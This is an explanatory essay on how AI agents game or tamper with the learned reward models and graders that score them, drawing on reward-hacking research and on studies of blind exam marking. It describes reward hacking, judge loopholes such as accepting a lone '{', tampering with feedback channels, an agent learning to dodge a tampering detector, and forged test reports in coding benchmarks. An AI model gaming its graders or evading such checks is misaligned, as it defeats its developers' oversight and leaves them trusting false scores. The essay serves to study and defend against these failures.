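# Protecting learned reward models from being gamed by the agent they score

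## Learned reward models and the ways an agent can game them

A learned reward model is trained on examples of human or machine judgement to score the work of another AI system, called the agent. The agent produces an answer, the reward model returns a score, and a training procedure adjusts the agent to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers use this arrangement for work that people can judge but cannot easily specify, such as a helpful reply or a readable summary. Because the score only approximates the judgement the model learned from, an agent can raise it either by doing better work or by producing work that the model scores too highly. The training procedure reinforces both. Raising the score without improving the work is called gaming, or reward hacking.

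Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the method to modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari player and asked which clip was better. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour of human time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team also spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips by hand, and the resulting backflip was much less elegant.

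### From comparisons to a score

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent marks. To turn comparisons into scores, a developer needs a rule that links the two, and the usual one is this:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

Here a and b are two answers to the same prompt, r(a) and r(b) are the scores that the reward model gives them, and P is the probability that a judge picks a over b. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. This rule is called the Bradley–Terry model. It is closely related to the Elo rating system in chess, which predicts who will win from the gap between two players' points.

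Training adjusts the reward model to assign the recorded choices as high a probability as possible. It does this by minimizing the average of −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all pairs, where r is the score the model gives an answer. A pair that the model ranks wrongly by a wide margin adds a lot to the average, while one that it ranks correctly by a wide margin adds almost nothing. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes no prediction.

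*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models and the method that most later work on language models follows. Labellers ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. In a test that held back one group of labellers at a time, the reward models predicted the absent group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the labellers whose choices they had learned from. The training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a reward model predicted a labeller's choices nearly as well as another labeller would. These accuracy figures don't show whether the errors are random or systematic, and an agent can exploit systematic errors.

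### How training uses the score

Reinforcement learning then changes the agent to raise its expected score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. In symbols, it maximises the average, over prompts x and the agent's own answers y, of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the agent now gives to answer y, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the price of drift. Averaged over the agent's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. The reason for charging a price is that the reward model learned from answers like the starting model's. As Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, explain, a changed agent writes answers unlike any in that data, and the reward model has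 to score them anyway.

Training uses an answer's advantage, which is its score minus the average score for the same prompt, to decide whether to make that answer more or less likely. A positive advantage raises the answer's probability, and a negative one lowers it. In a popular method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the agent writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer's score is compared with the group's average. In practice GRPO also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. Suppose the agent writes eight answers, and a grader (any model that scores the agent's work) can only accept or reject each one. If the grader accepts six, each of the six has an advantage of about 0.5. If it accepts only one, that answer has an advantage of about 2.5, so training reinforces it strongly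 even if the grader was wrong to accept it.

Because the procedure subtracts an average, a grader's errors matter only if they differ between answers. A grader that scores every answer two points too high does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the same is true when picking the best of several answers, since a constant error doesn't change their ranking.

### Over-optimisation

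Train an agent hard enough against a fixed grader and the score can keep climbing while real quality stalls or falls. This is over-optimisation, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set out to measure it. They needed far more labels than they could afford from people, so they let one large reward model, the "gold" model, stand in for human judgement. Its preferences supplied the data for smaller reward models. They then optimised against the smaller models and watched what happened to the gold score, which rose and later declined. When they drew n answers and kept the one with the top score, the gold score followed

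R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β (a different β from the drift price above) are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and beyond that point harder selection makes the chosen answers worse. More comparison data gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation. The drift penalty was a disappointment: for a given amount of drift the gold score was the same with or without it, so the penalty worked much like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

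A reward model with decent accuracy can still be gamed, as a toy example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows. A model gives one of three answers to a prompt, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, and their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The score is 60% acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature, which the rare answer has so much of that it gets the highest score despite being the worst. This error would go unnoticed in ordinary samples, because the score ranks the two common answers correctly and the rare one hardly ever appears. Training multiplies each answer's probability by an amount that grows exponentially with its score, so if the optimization is strong enough, most of the probability ends up on the third answer.

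The rise and fall isn't a law of nature, then. It depends on whether the errors lie where the optimisation leads. But there is a limit on how much a given stock of comparisons can buy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true quality can be no larger than

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, and p is the share of them that are relevant to any one prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit, so the permitted drift should grow only with the logarithm of the data. That is slow. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the range in their experiments, the square root of log M grows by about 40%. The measured gains fitted the predicted curve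 closely, though a 70-billion-parameter model played the part of the humans, and the experiments selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train an agent.

### Scalar models and prompted judges

The trained reward models described so far are scalar models. They take in a prompt and an answer, and a final layer converts the network's internal state into a single number. *RRC* (2026) contrasts them with generative reward models, which write a judgement in words. *RightDiff* (2026) adds another family, off-the-shelf language models prompted to act as judges without being trained for the task.

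The difference between scalar reward models and prompted judges matters when keeping information from a grader. A scalar model can react only to its input, which in the standard design is the prompt and the answer. If it favours one agent over another, the reason must lie in that text. A prompted judge is also limited to its input and what it learned in training, but its input can also include instructions, a rubric (a list of criteria to check one by one), the agent's name, and perhaps the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). The judge can also draw inferences from all this before scoring. Much of the evidence on what graders infer comes from prompted judges, so the biases researchers find there may not appear in scalar models.

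### Three routes to an undeserved score

The simplest way for an agent to game a learned reward model is to exploit the grader's errors. In an early case, from the 2017 experiments on human preferences, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The error came mostly from the people comparing the clips, who mistook this for success and whose choices trained the reward model. OpenAI addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

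Other errors arise in the reward model itself. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that gave high scores to answers containing apologies. The agent apologised persistently, and the training run collapsed. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, their Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced endless volleys.

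Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained agents on mathematics problems against prompted language-model judges, some of which accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. One judge accepted each of these on more than 60% of the problems. To predict which string an agent would exploit first, the researchers multiplied how often the agent produced each string before training against the judge by how often the judge accepted it. The string with the highest product was exploited first in all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, while the judge's acceptance rate alone picked the right string in only six. Exploitation happened only on hard problems, where an accepted trick is often the only success in its group of answers and so has a large advantage. These results may not show how often exploitation would normally occur, because the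 researchers had planted the strings in the agents' earlier training. Agents without the planted strings exploited nothing within 300 steps.

An agent can also tamper with the scoring process itself by changing its code, its inputs or the data it learns from. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) imagines a cleaning robot that earns reward when there are no messes and therefore disables its own vision. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes interference with the reward function, including the feedback that trains it, from interference with the information that reaches it. On this account, an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper whenever it can do so and doing so would increase its observed reward. The paper reserves the word "gaming" for other exploits, whereas the broader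 usage counts tampering as one kind of gaming. The line between tampering and other exploits is not always sharp. For example, the robot hand controlled what the camera could see without touching the camera.

The last route depends on what the grader infers about the agent. An identity cue is any feature of the work or its context from which a grader can infer who or what produced it, such as a name, a formatting habit or a favourite phrase. The grader may then mark the work up or down because of that inference. One form is self-preference, where a grader scores its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. This route is open whenever the score changes with the cue, even if the agent is not trying to be recognised and the grader is not trying to help or hurt anyone.

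*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a prompted judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, with reward hacking occurring when training increases the bias. Favouritism is part of the bias. If a grader favours all of an agent's answers to a prompt equally, the favour disappears when the training procedure subtracts the average score, though it would still distort a comparison between two agents. But some answers will usually carry the cue that triggers the favouritism more strongly than others, and those will have a higher advantage. Training should then make the cue more common, so an agent that showed it only faintly at first could end up showing it strongly. A grader that penalises the cue would instead teach the agent to hide it.

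### Four separations between grader and agent

One protection is to prevent the agent from altering the scoring. The developer must either keep the code, inputs and feedback out of the agent's reach or, as in decoupled approval, collect feedback in a way that the agent's actions cannot corrupt. This blocks tampering but does not fix a judge model that accepts "{" as an answer.

A developer can also blind the grader by withholding irrelevant facts about the agent, as when examiners mark scripts without the candidates' names. Blinding removes the obvious identity cues, but the answer has to stay, along with any cues in it.

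Hiding the rubric from an agent stops it from tailoring its output to each criterion. But the agent still receives scores, which carry information about the criteria. In the runs of Lyu and colleagues, the judge's verdicts were the only reward, and agents learned from them to exploit the judge's loopholes.

A reward model should not be the agent itself or a closely related model, since related models may share blind spots and stylistic tendencies. The standard recipe goes against this: in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the reward model and the agent both began as fine-tuned GPT-3 models. Gao and colleagues also used GPT-3 models for both, and Wolf and colleagues used Pythia models for both. Reusing a model that is already available is cheap and convenient, so getting an unrelated reward model takes extra effort.

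## What blind marking achieves in examinations

Public examinations have much the same problem as reward models, because candidates want high marks, markers have biases, and many answers take judgement to mark. Examinations usually combine blind marking, where the marker does not know whose work it is, with other safeguards. All the evidence below comes from human markers, so it bears only indirectly on trained reward models and prompted judges.

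*Do gender stereotypes reduce girls' or boys' human capital outcomes?* (Lavy, 2008) describes how Israel's matriculation exams, which students need for university admission, are marked. Students write an ID number on the booklet instead of a name, two outside examiners mark each booklet independently, and the student gets the average. The ID number guards against favouritism, and outside examiners have less reason to inflate marks than a student's own teacher does. Averaging the two marks reduces the effect of one careless or eccentric marker's errors, but it doesn't help with a bias that both markers share.

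Exam boards often combine blind marking with three other safeguards. They seal the question papers until the exam starts so that candidates can't memorise answers. They give every marker the same scheme for what earns each mark, which leaves less to personal taste. They also add scripts of known standard to markers' piles to catch anyone who marks too harshly or too generously. None of these measures can replace another. For example, a marker who gives every anonymous test script the right mark might still favour girls when names are visible.

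The Israeli system also checks teachers' marking, since half of each final mark comes from a school exam marked by the student's own teacher. Teachers tend to be generous. In Bible studies, the average was 75.0 on the school exam and 63.6 on the state exam. If a school's average on its own exam is at least 20 points above its average on the state exam, or at least 10 below, and the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, the education ministry cuts the weight of the school's score from 50% to 30% or 10%. A school that keeps producing such gaps can lose the right to submit scores.

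### Comparing a teacher's marks with a stranger's

Lavy used these two scores to look for gender bias. The school exam has the same format as the state exam and draws on the same bank of questions, and students usually sit it one to three weeks earlier. The main difference is that the teacher knows who wrote the answers. Lavy estimated

score = a + b·(male) + c·(non-blind) + g·(male and non-blind)

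where b is the gap between boys and girls under blind marking, c is the general generosity of teachers, and g is how much the gap changes when the marker knows the student. Because every student has both scores, a lasting difference in ability between boys and girls can't produce g.

Lavy found that non-blind marking disadvantaged boys in all nine subjects, whereas earlier research had suggested that stereotypes would hurt girls. The disadvantage ranged from 0.053 standard deviations in literature to 0.180 in English, or roughly one to three marks out of 100. In English it was large enough to put boys behind girls, although boys were 0.114 standard deviations ahead on the blind exam.

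It's less clear that g measures prejudice. A teacher may mark a boy down for disrupting lessons, or take account of his earlier exams, which the rules allow. The teacher's and examiner's scores then measure somewhat different things. Lavy had no data on behaviour, so he adjusted for the scores that teachers had given the same students in earlier exams. The estimate fell from 0.122 to 0.059 in biology and from 0.055 to 0.017 in chemistry, but changed much less in most other subjects. This adjustment is hard to interpret, because the earlier scores could also reflect bad behaviour or the same bias.

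Lavy blames the teachers mainly because the gap varied with their age, gender and experience. That is suggestive, but teachers could also differ in how much they penalise bad behaviour. He also looked at students who wrote a thesis, which an external examiner marks after meeting them. Neither score was blind in this case, and the extra penalty for boys almost disappeared, as one would expect if anonymity explained the gap. But this estimate had a standard error of 0.123, so it can't rule out a penalty as large as the one in English.

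The state exam may not have been fully blind either, because examiners can often guess a student's gender from handwriting, and Hebrew verbs change with gender. Lavy found similar gaps in subjects where students mostly write numbers or tick boxes, so these clues probably don't explain his result.

### Marking the same paper with and without a name

A cleaner test is to hold the exam paper fixed and change only what the marker knows about its author. Rangvid (2018), in *Gender Discrimination in Exam Grading?*, could do this because of a mistake in Denmark. Until 2015, a student's own teacher and an external examiner jointly marked the school-leaving essays, which carried the student's full name. In 2016 the ministry dropped the teacher and replaced the name with an existing student number, but the number began with the first four letters of the student's first name. Those letters are sometimes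 ambiguous ("joha1234" could be Johannes or Johanne), but for many other names they reveal the student's gender. The ministry had chosen these numbers partly because they seemed less likely than fully anonymous ones to cause mix-ups between students.

Rangvid could therefore compare students whose number hid their gender with students whose number revealed it. She also had data from an experiment in which examiners re-marked a random sample of the same papers with all identifying information removed. Students typed their answers, so handwriting could not influence the marks. Her working paper reports that blind marking raised boys' essay marks by about 5–8% of a standard deviation relative to girls', and girls' maths marks by 1–3%, though both estimates are imprecise. The published version, *Gender Discrimination in Exam Grading?* (2019), concludes that the results from both methods are evidence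 against any systematic gender bias. The working paper's essay estimates are about as large as Lavy's smaller ones, so the two countries may differ less than the studies' main conclusions suggest.

The Danish result is consistent with much of Lavy's gap coming from teachers knowing their students. Blinding in Denmark hid only the first names of students the markers didn't know, while blinding in Israel removed everything a teacher had learned about a student over the year. However, Rangvid cites a Swedish experiment by Hinnerich and colleagues that compared teachers' marks for their own students' essays with blind marks for the same essays and found no gender bias. Swedish teachers may be fairer, or part of the Israeli gap may have come from using two separate exams.

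University studies don't settle what blind marking achieves. At Roskilde University in Denmark, names were visible on a quantitative methods exam in 2018 and hidden in 2019, and *A quasi-experimental study of ethnic and gender bias in university grading* reports no evidence of gender or ethnic bias. Jansson and Tyrefors (2025) report in *The effect of an anonymous grading reform* that two studies of Stockholm University's 2009 switch to anonymous exams reached conflicting conclusions. The direction of bias can also vary by subject. In *Stereotypes, Discrimination and the Gender Gap in Science*, Breda and Ly found that the entrance exam of a French elite college favoured women in subjects seen as male, such as maths, and men in subjects seen as female, such as literature.

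### Before and after anonymous marking

*A large-scale examination of the effectiveness of anonymous marking* (Hinton and Higson, 2017) uses the records of 30,674 students at one UK university that made written exams and coursework anonymous in 2005–06. It compares students who left before the change with students who arrived after it. In the regressions, women's lead over men in written exams shrank from 3.92 to 3.27 percentage points, and white students' lead over Black students shrank from 5.67 to 5.30. Hinton and Higson call the effect of anonymous marking negligible.

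Oral exams cannot be anonymous, yet White students' lead over Black students in them halved, from 4.89 to 2.45 points, a much bigger fall than in the written exams. Something other than anonymity must have changed, perhaps the teaching or the markers' awareness of their own biases. The gender figures seem to support anonymity slightly more, since women's lead fell from 2.93 to 1.68 points in coursework and hardly changed in oral exams.

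However, this study can't show how biased the markers were. A gap between two groups' marks can come from schooling, stress or many other things that blinding doesn't affect, so a gap that remains under anonymous marking isn't evidence that blinding failed. A small change in the gap doesn't show that the original marking was fair either, because different students sat the exams before and after.

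Pitt and Winstone (2018), in *The Impact of Anonymous Marking on Students' Perceptions of Fairness*, found no clear evidence that anonymity raised or lowered the grades of any group of UK undergraduates, but their results suggest that it may make feedback less useful and weaken students' relationships with lecturers.

### When markers can infer what the exam office hid

In *Discrimination between Religious and Non-Religious Groups*, Lavy, Sand and Shayo (2021) returned to the Israeli exams with data from 2010–2015 to test whether religious and secular examiners favoured students like themselves. The booklets showed only an ID number and a school code, but most religious Jews write BS"D, short for an Aramaic phrase meaning "with the help of heaven", at the top of every document. Examiners could also look up the school code.

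*The Surprisingly Small Effects of Religion-Based Discrimination in Education* (Lavy, Sand and Shayo, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, checks how reliably the inscription revealed a student's type of school. In a sample of 442 booklets, its presence or absence matched the type of school 83% of the time. Only 2–3% of students at secular schools wrote it, but 26% of religious-school students in the maths sample and 39% in the Hebrew sample left it out. Even those students were easy to identify, because the exam office sent all the booklets from one classroom to the same two examiners, and an examiner who saw the inscription on most of them could guess that the rest came from the same type of school.

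A computer picked the examiners at random, which meant that religious and secular examiners received similar work. Lavy and colleagues could then estimate

mark = a₀ + a₁·(religious student) + a₂·(religious examiner) + a₃·(both)

with adjustments for the exam, the year and, in their preferred version, the individual student. Any average difference in the quality of the two groups' work goes into a₁, and any difference in how strict the two groups of examiners are goes into a₂. What remains, a₃, is the in-group bias: the extra generosity of religious examiners, relative to secular ones, when the student is religious.

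Across about 3.6 million marks, a₃ was 0.010 standard deviations (standard error 0.006), which Lavy and colleagues put at 0.235 points out of 100 in raw marks. Comparing two examiners' marks for the same booklet gave a similar but more precise figure of 0.008 (standard error 0.003). As a check, the researchers ran the same analysis on the school exam marks, which teachers had submitted before the external examiners saw any booklets, and found no effect.

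The bias was 0.78 points among male examiners and 0.19 among female examiners, with the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. It was also larger where a small change in the score mattered. Among booklets that received 99 or 100 from a male examiner, a match in religiosity raised the chance of a perfect score by about 11 percentage points. Most of this came from religious men, who made up only 5% of the examiners.

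Examiners could usually tell which group a student belonged to, but most of them barely acted on it, so imperfect blinding need not distort marks much. Lavy and colleagues suggest that the bias was small partly because 83% of the examiners were women and many lived among people of the other group. Neither reason has an obvious counterpart in an AI grader. The method also can't detect prejudice against religious students that religious and secular examiners share equally, because that prejudice would be included in a₁ and look like weaker work.

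### What carries over to AI graders

The Danish method also suits AI graders, and it should be easier to use with them than with people. A developer can have the same answer scored with and without the agent's name as often as needed, and a grader that starts afresh each time won't remember the earlier score. A clue inside the answer, like BS"D, is harder to remove without changing the work. As with human graders, comparing two AI graders reveals only the biases on which they differ, so two closely related models could share a bias and appear to confirm each other's scores.

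Fairness between candidates matters less in training, where there is often only one candidate. Favouritism matters there when the reward model favours some of the agent's answers over others, since equal favour cancels out.

Blinding also does nothing about a candidate who learns to please markers. If examiners overrate long essays, a student who writes long essays benefits whether or not the examiners know who wrote them. The judges that accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer would presumably have accepted it from anyone. Human candidates learn such tricks too, but they get few chances to practise on the real examiners. The Israeli students averaged about five booklets each in the 2010–2015 data, roughly two million in all. A training run that scores 1,000 answers at each of 2,000 steps gives a single agent two million scores, and adjusts the agent after every step.

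This makes it risky to dismiss the Israeli bias as small, even though a quarter of a point rarely changes a student's life. Suppose a grader scores eight equally good answers and adds a quarter of a point to the four that contain a favourite phrase. GRPO gives those four an advantage of +1 and the other four −1. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a bonus of a hundredth of a point would produce the same advantages. In practice the answers would also differ in quality, which would swamp so small a bonus in any one group. But if the phrase is unrelated to quality, those differences average out over many groups, while the bonus always pushes in the same direction.

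## Keeping the agent from altering the scoring process

A developer has to secure the scoring process before deciding what the grader should see, because limiting what it sees would achieve nothing if the agent could edit its own scores. The agent must not be able to tamper with the grader's code or weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output), or with the record the grader reads, such as a log of the agent's actions or a file of test results. The feedback from which the grader learns also needs protection, since an agent could corrupt it by editing the data or by influencing the people who provide it.

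A language model that only answers questions has little chance to alter the scoring process. The danger grows when an agent can run commands, edit files or talk to the people who judge it. The evidence on preventing tampering comes from theory, simulated worlds and benchmarks that grade code by running it. Little of it involves trained reward models or prompted judges, but most of the reasoning applies to any grader whose scores are used for training.

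### Tampering with the reward function or with its inputs

To illustrate tampering with the reward function itself, Everitt and colleagues use a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds only. At each step the agent's reward is

w₁ · (diamonds in the goal area) + w₂ · (rocks in the goal area)

where each weight is either +1 or −1. The weights start out wrong and reward rocks. The user corrects them if the agent walks past, but the agent can also flip a weight by standing on a particular square. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent does best by setting both weights to +1 and collecting everything.

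One remedy is to have the agent plan with its current reward function. At time k, an ordinary agent chooses actions to maximise the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future steps t, where S_t is the state of the world and Θ_t is the reward function in force at step t. The modified agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) instead. It simulates where its actions would lead and scores every outcome with Θ_k, its current reward function. The agent then gains nothing by rewriting the reward function, because the new version isn't used to score the plan.

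If the agent's planning takes into account that a new reward function would change its later behaviour, the agent has a reason to prevent any change, including a legitimate correction. This is a problem when the current reward function is wrong. On the grid, such an agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. The agent can instead plan as if it would always follow its current reward function. It then has no reason to seek or avoid changes, so it doesn't steer around the user and ends up gathering diamonds. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

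The proof for the second design assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption would fail if, for example, other parties could read the reward function and would cooperate more with an agent whose reward function looked friendly. The agent would then have a reason to edit its reward function.

A sound reward function can still receive false information. In another version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera lens. One solution is to score the whole history of actions and observations, which would include the agent placing the pictures. Another is to score the agent's internal beliefs about where the diamonds are. An agent that has to predict what it will see later needs accurate beliefs, even while its camera shows fakes. But the reward function would have to interpret those beliefs correctly, or the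 agent could exploit its errors.

An agent that shares a camera with its grader has some reason to keep the images accurate, because it needs the information too. Everitt and colleagues point out that this reason disappears when the agent and grader use different observations. That case is more worrying for AI training, because the grader often reads a log that the agent has no other use for.

It's not obvious how to apply these remedies to language models. They were designed for agents that plan by evaluating possible futures, whereas the usual way of training language models makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If an agent tampers with the scoring process and gets a high score, training reinforces the tampering whether or not the agent planned it.

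### Feedback that the agent cannot steer

A learned reward model changes whenever it trains on new judgements, which gives the agent a chance to influence what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, set out what it would take to rule this out. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward function it arrives at depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but can't change. In symbols, there must be some rule P(R | μ) for which

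P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where R is a possible reward function, h is the history of what the agent has done and observed, and the sum runs over every environment μ that the agent might be in. The agent's actions can affect P(μ | h), which is how much it knows about its environment. They can't affect P(R | μ), which is how likely R is to be the right reward function in that environment.

Their running example is a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking is the easier career, so a child who settles on banking gets a reward of 10, while one who settles on medicine gets 1. Whether the process is uninfluenceable depends on what the parents would say:

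- If the parents agree with each other, but the child doesn't know which career they favour, asking either of them reveals a fact. The process is uninfluenceable.
- If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this process riggable, because the child's action changes the reward function it can expect to end up with.
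- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child can't shift the odds by choosing whom to ask. The process is unriggable, but it is still influenceable. Suppose the mother would in fact say "banker" and the father "doctor". There is then no fact about which career is right, because the answer depends on whom the child asks.

A child in the riggable case will even give up points to get the easier goal. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point regardless of the career, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking its father.

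An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process, as a chess example shows. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards, so that it earns one if its opponent wins. The chance of earning a reward for a white win is 50% either way, so the process counts as unriggable. But the agent gains by swapping, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

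The proposed fix is to use the reward function that the process would have produced if the agent had followed some fixed default behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with instructions in an envelope. An agent told to pursue whatever the envelope contains an hour from now can choose its own goal by writing the message itself. It can't affect its goal if it is told to pursue whatever someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, or whatever the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on.

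The test used a small grid world where the default was to go straight to the mother, which made her answer the correct one. In one setting, both parents would say "doctor". The ordinary agent learned not to ask, because its reward function stayed an even mixture of the two careers until it asked. It went for the banker's money and scored 4.9 by its own reward function, but −0.1 by the correct one. The agent with the counterfactual reward function went straight for the stethoscope and scored 0.9. These agents already knew how the parents would answer, which is a lot to assume of an agent in the real world.

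If a reward model learns from comparisons collected in advance and then stays fixed, the agent can't influence it by steering the people who made the comparisons, since they have finished. However, a fixed reward model can still fail, as one did when a Pong player trained on it learned to play endless volleys. Updating the model on fresh data avoids such failures but lets the agent influence the feedback again. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Even if the agent can't influence the process, it still has a reason to gather information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might do so by interrogating the user forcefully.

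### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose a way to keep collecting feedback while the agent acts. A supervisor scores how good an action would be overall, including its later consequences. Because the score already covers the future, the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval now. Each step of training then goes as follows:

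1. The agent observes the current state.
2. It draws two actions independently from its own probabilities. One is the action it will take, and the other is a query to submit for approval.
3. It takes the action, which may corrupt the channel that carries the supervisor's scores.
4. The supervisor scores the query, and the agent receives that score plus whatever the corruption has added.
5. Training makes the query more or less likely, depending on the score. The action that the agent took has no direct effect on this update except through the corruption.

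A two-action example from the paper shows why this helps. Honest work has a true approval of 1 and tampering has 0, but tampering adds 10 to every approval given at that step. Ordinary training scores the agent on the action it took, so honest work gets 1, tampering gets 0 + 10 = 10, and the agent learns to tamper.

With decoupling, the action the agent takes is chosen independently of the action it queries. If the agent tampers with probability p at a given step, and tampering adds 10 to the score, a query about honest work receives 1 + 10p on average and a query about tampering receives 0 + 10p. When the agent tampers 30% of the time, the averages are 4 and 3. Honest work scores 1 higher on average whatever p is, so training favours it.

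The same argument works for more than two actions. Training changes the agent's parameters in proportion to

(δ + c) · ∇ log π(k)

where δ is the true approval of query k, c is the corruption, π(k) is the probability that the agent submits k, and ∇ is the direction in parameter space that increases log π(k) fastest. Averaged over the agent's own queries, ∇ log π(k) is zero. Since c doesn't depend on which query the agent happened to draw, its contribution also averages to zero. The corruption adds noise but doesn't favour any action, much as a grader's equal favour to all of an agent's answers cancels out in GRPO.

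The proof fails if tampering helps some queries more than others. Suppose it adds 10 only to queries about tampering, and the agent tampers with probability p. Honest work then receives 1 on average and tampering receives 10p. Honest work scores higher as long as the agent tampers less than 10% of the time. Above 10%, tampering scores higher, so training makes it more common, which increases its lead. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and concede that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect that decoupling could still work if the agent rarely takes such actions, which fits the 10% threshold in this example. The threshold also means that the agent's behaviour at the start of training could decide the outcome.

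Drawing the action and the query independently at each step may not be enough either. Uesato and colleagues also built a version of their method on Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value. In the original two-action example, where every query receives the bonus, this version often learned to tamper. The agent's probabilities change during training, and when it tampers often it also asks about tampering often, so those queries receive more than their share of the bonus. A corrected version gives each update less weight the more likely the agent was to make that query. Over 100 runs with random starting estimates, the corrected version favoured honest work more than 80% of the time in 98 runs. The uncorrected version did so in 15 runs, and approval training without decoupling did so in none.

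The main experiments used REALab, a simulated 3D world that stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks. The agent is supposed to collect apples, but it can also tamper with the feedback by pushing the blocks. The supervisor was a neural network trained on the true rewards, and it did not penalise tampering. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

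| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval without decoupling | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward through a channel the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the bottom row had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% probably reflects accidents. The agent trained with decoupled approval had the same rate. But most of the improvement came from replacing reward with approval, which removed the benefit of setting up future chances to tamper. Decoupling accounts only for the fall from 18% to 6%. It made no difference in another task, where the supervisor did penalise tampering and agents trained with either approval method in the table tampered in 1% of episodes. Each 3D result is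 also an average of only two training runs.

Decoupling mattered more in 1,000 small, randomly generated problems with large corruptions. Uesato and colleagues counted a run as a success if the agent earned more than 80% of the supervisor's own return. Decoupled approval succeeded on all 1,000 problems, while approval without decoupling succeeded on 35%.

The tampering penalty failed because an agent can learn to game a detector that is part of its training signal, as it can other graders. When tested on a separate agent that had not trained against it, the detector caught every episode in which tampering occurred. But an agent trained against the detector learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

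Decoupled approval also makes the supervisor's job harder, because the supervisor has to judge an action that the agent didn't take. This might be manageable for a proposed command whose effects are easy to foresee, but it is much less practical for a long program, which a grader usually has to run. The proof also fails when a program forges its own test report, because this raises that program's score without raising other programs' scores.

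### Running the grader with separate privileges

When a grader has to run an agent's work, the main protection is privilege separation, a standard computer security principle that gives each part of a system only the access it needs. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) applies it to benchmarks for coding agents. These benchmarks aren't necessarily used to train agents, but a grader that gives a false pass in a benchmark would give a false reward in training.

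Houlamy and colleagues describe a few broad types of weakness in existing benchmarks. Some benchmarks leave expected answers or hidden tests where the agent can find them. Some accept a report of success produced by the agent's own code, or let the agent modify the tests and the tools that run them. Files left over from one test can affect the next, and malformed output can crash the software that reads it. An agent may also be able to use the network in ways the task doesn't require. They cite an automated auditor, BenchJack, that got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving their tasks.

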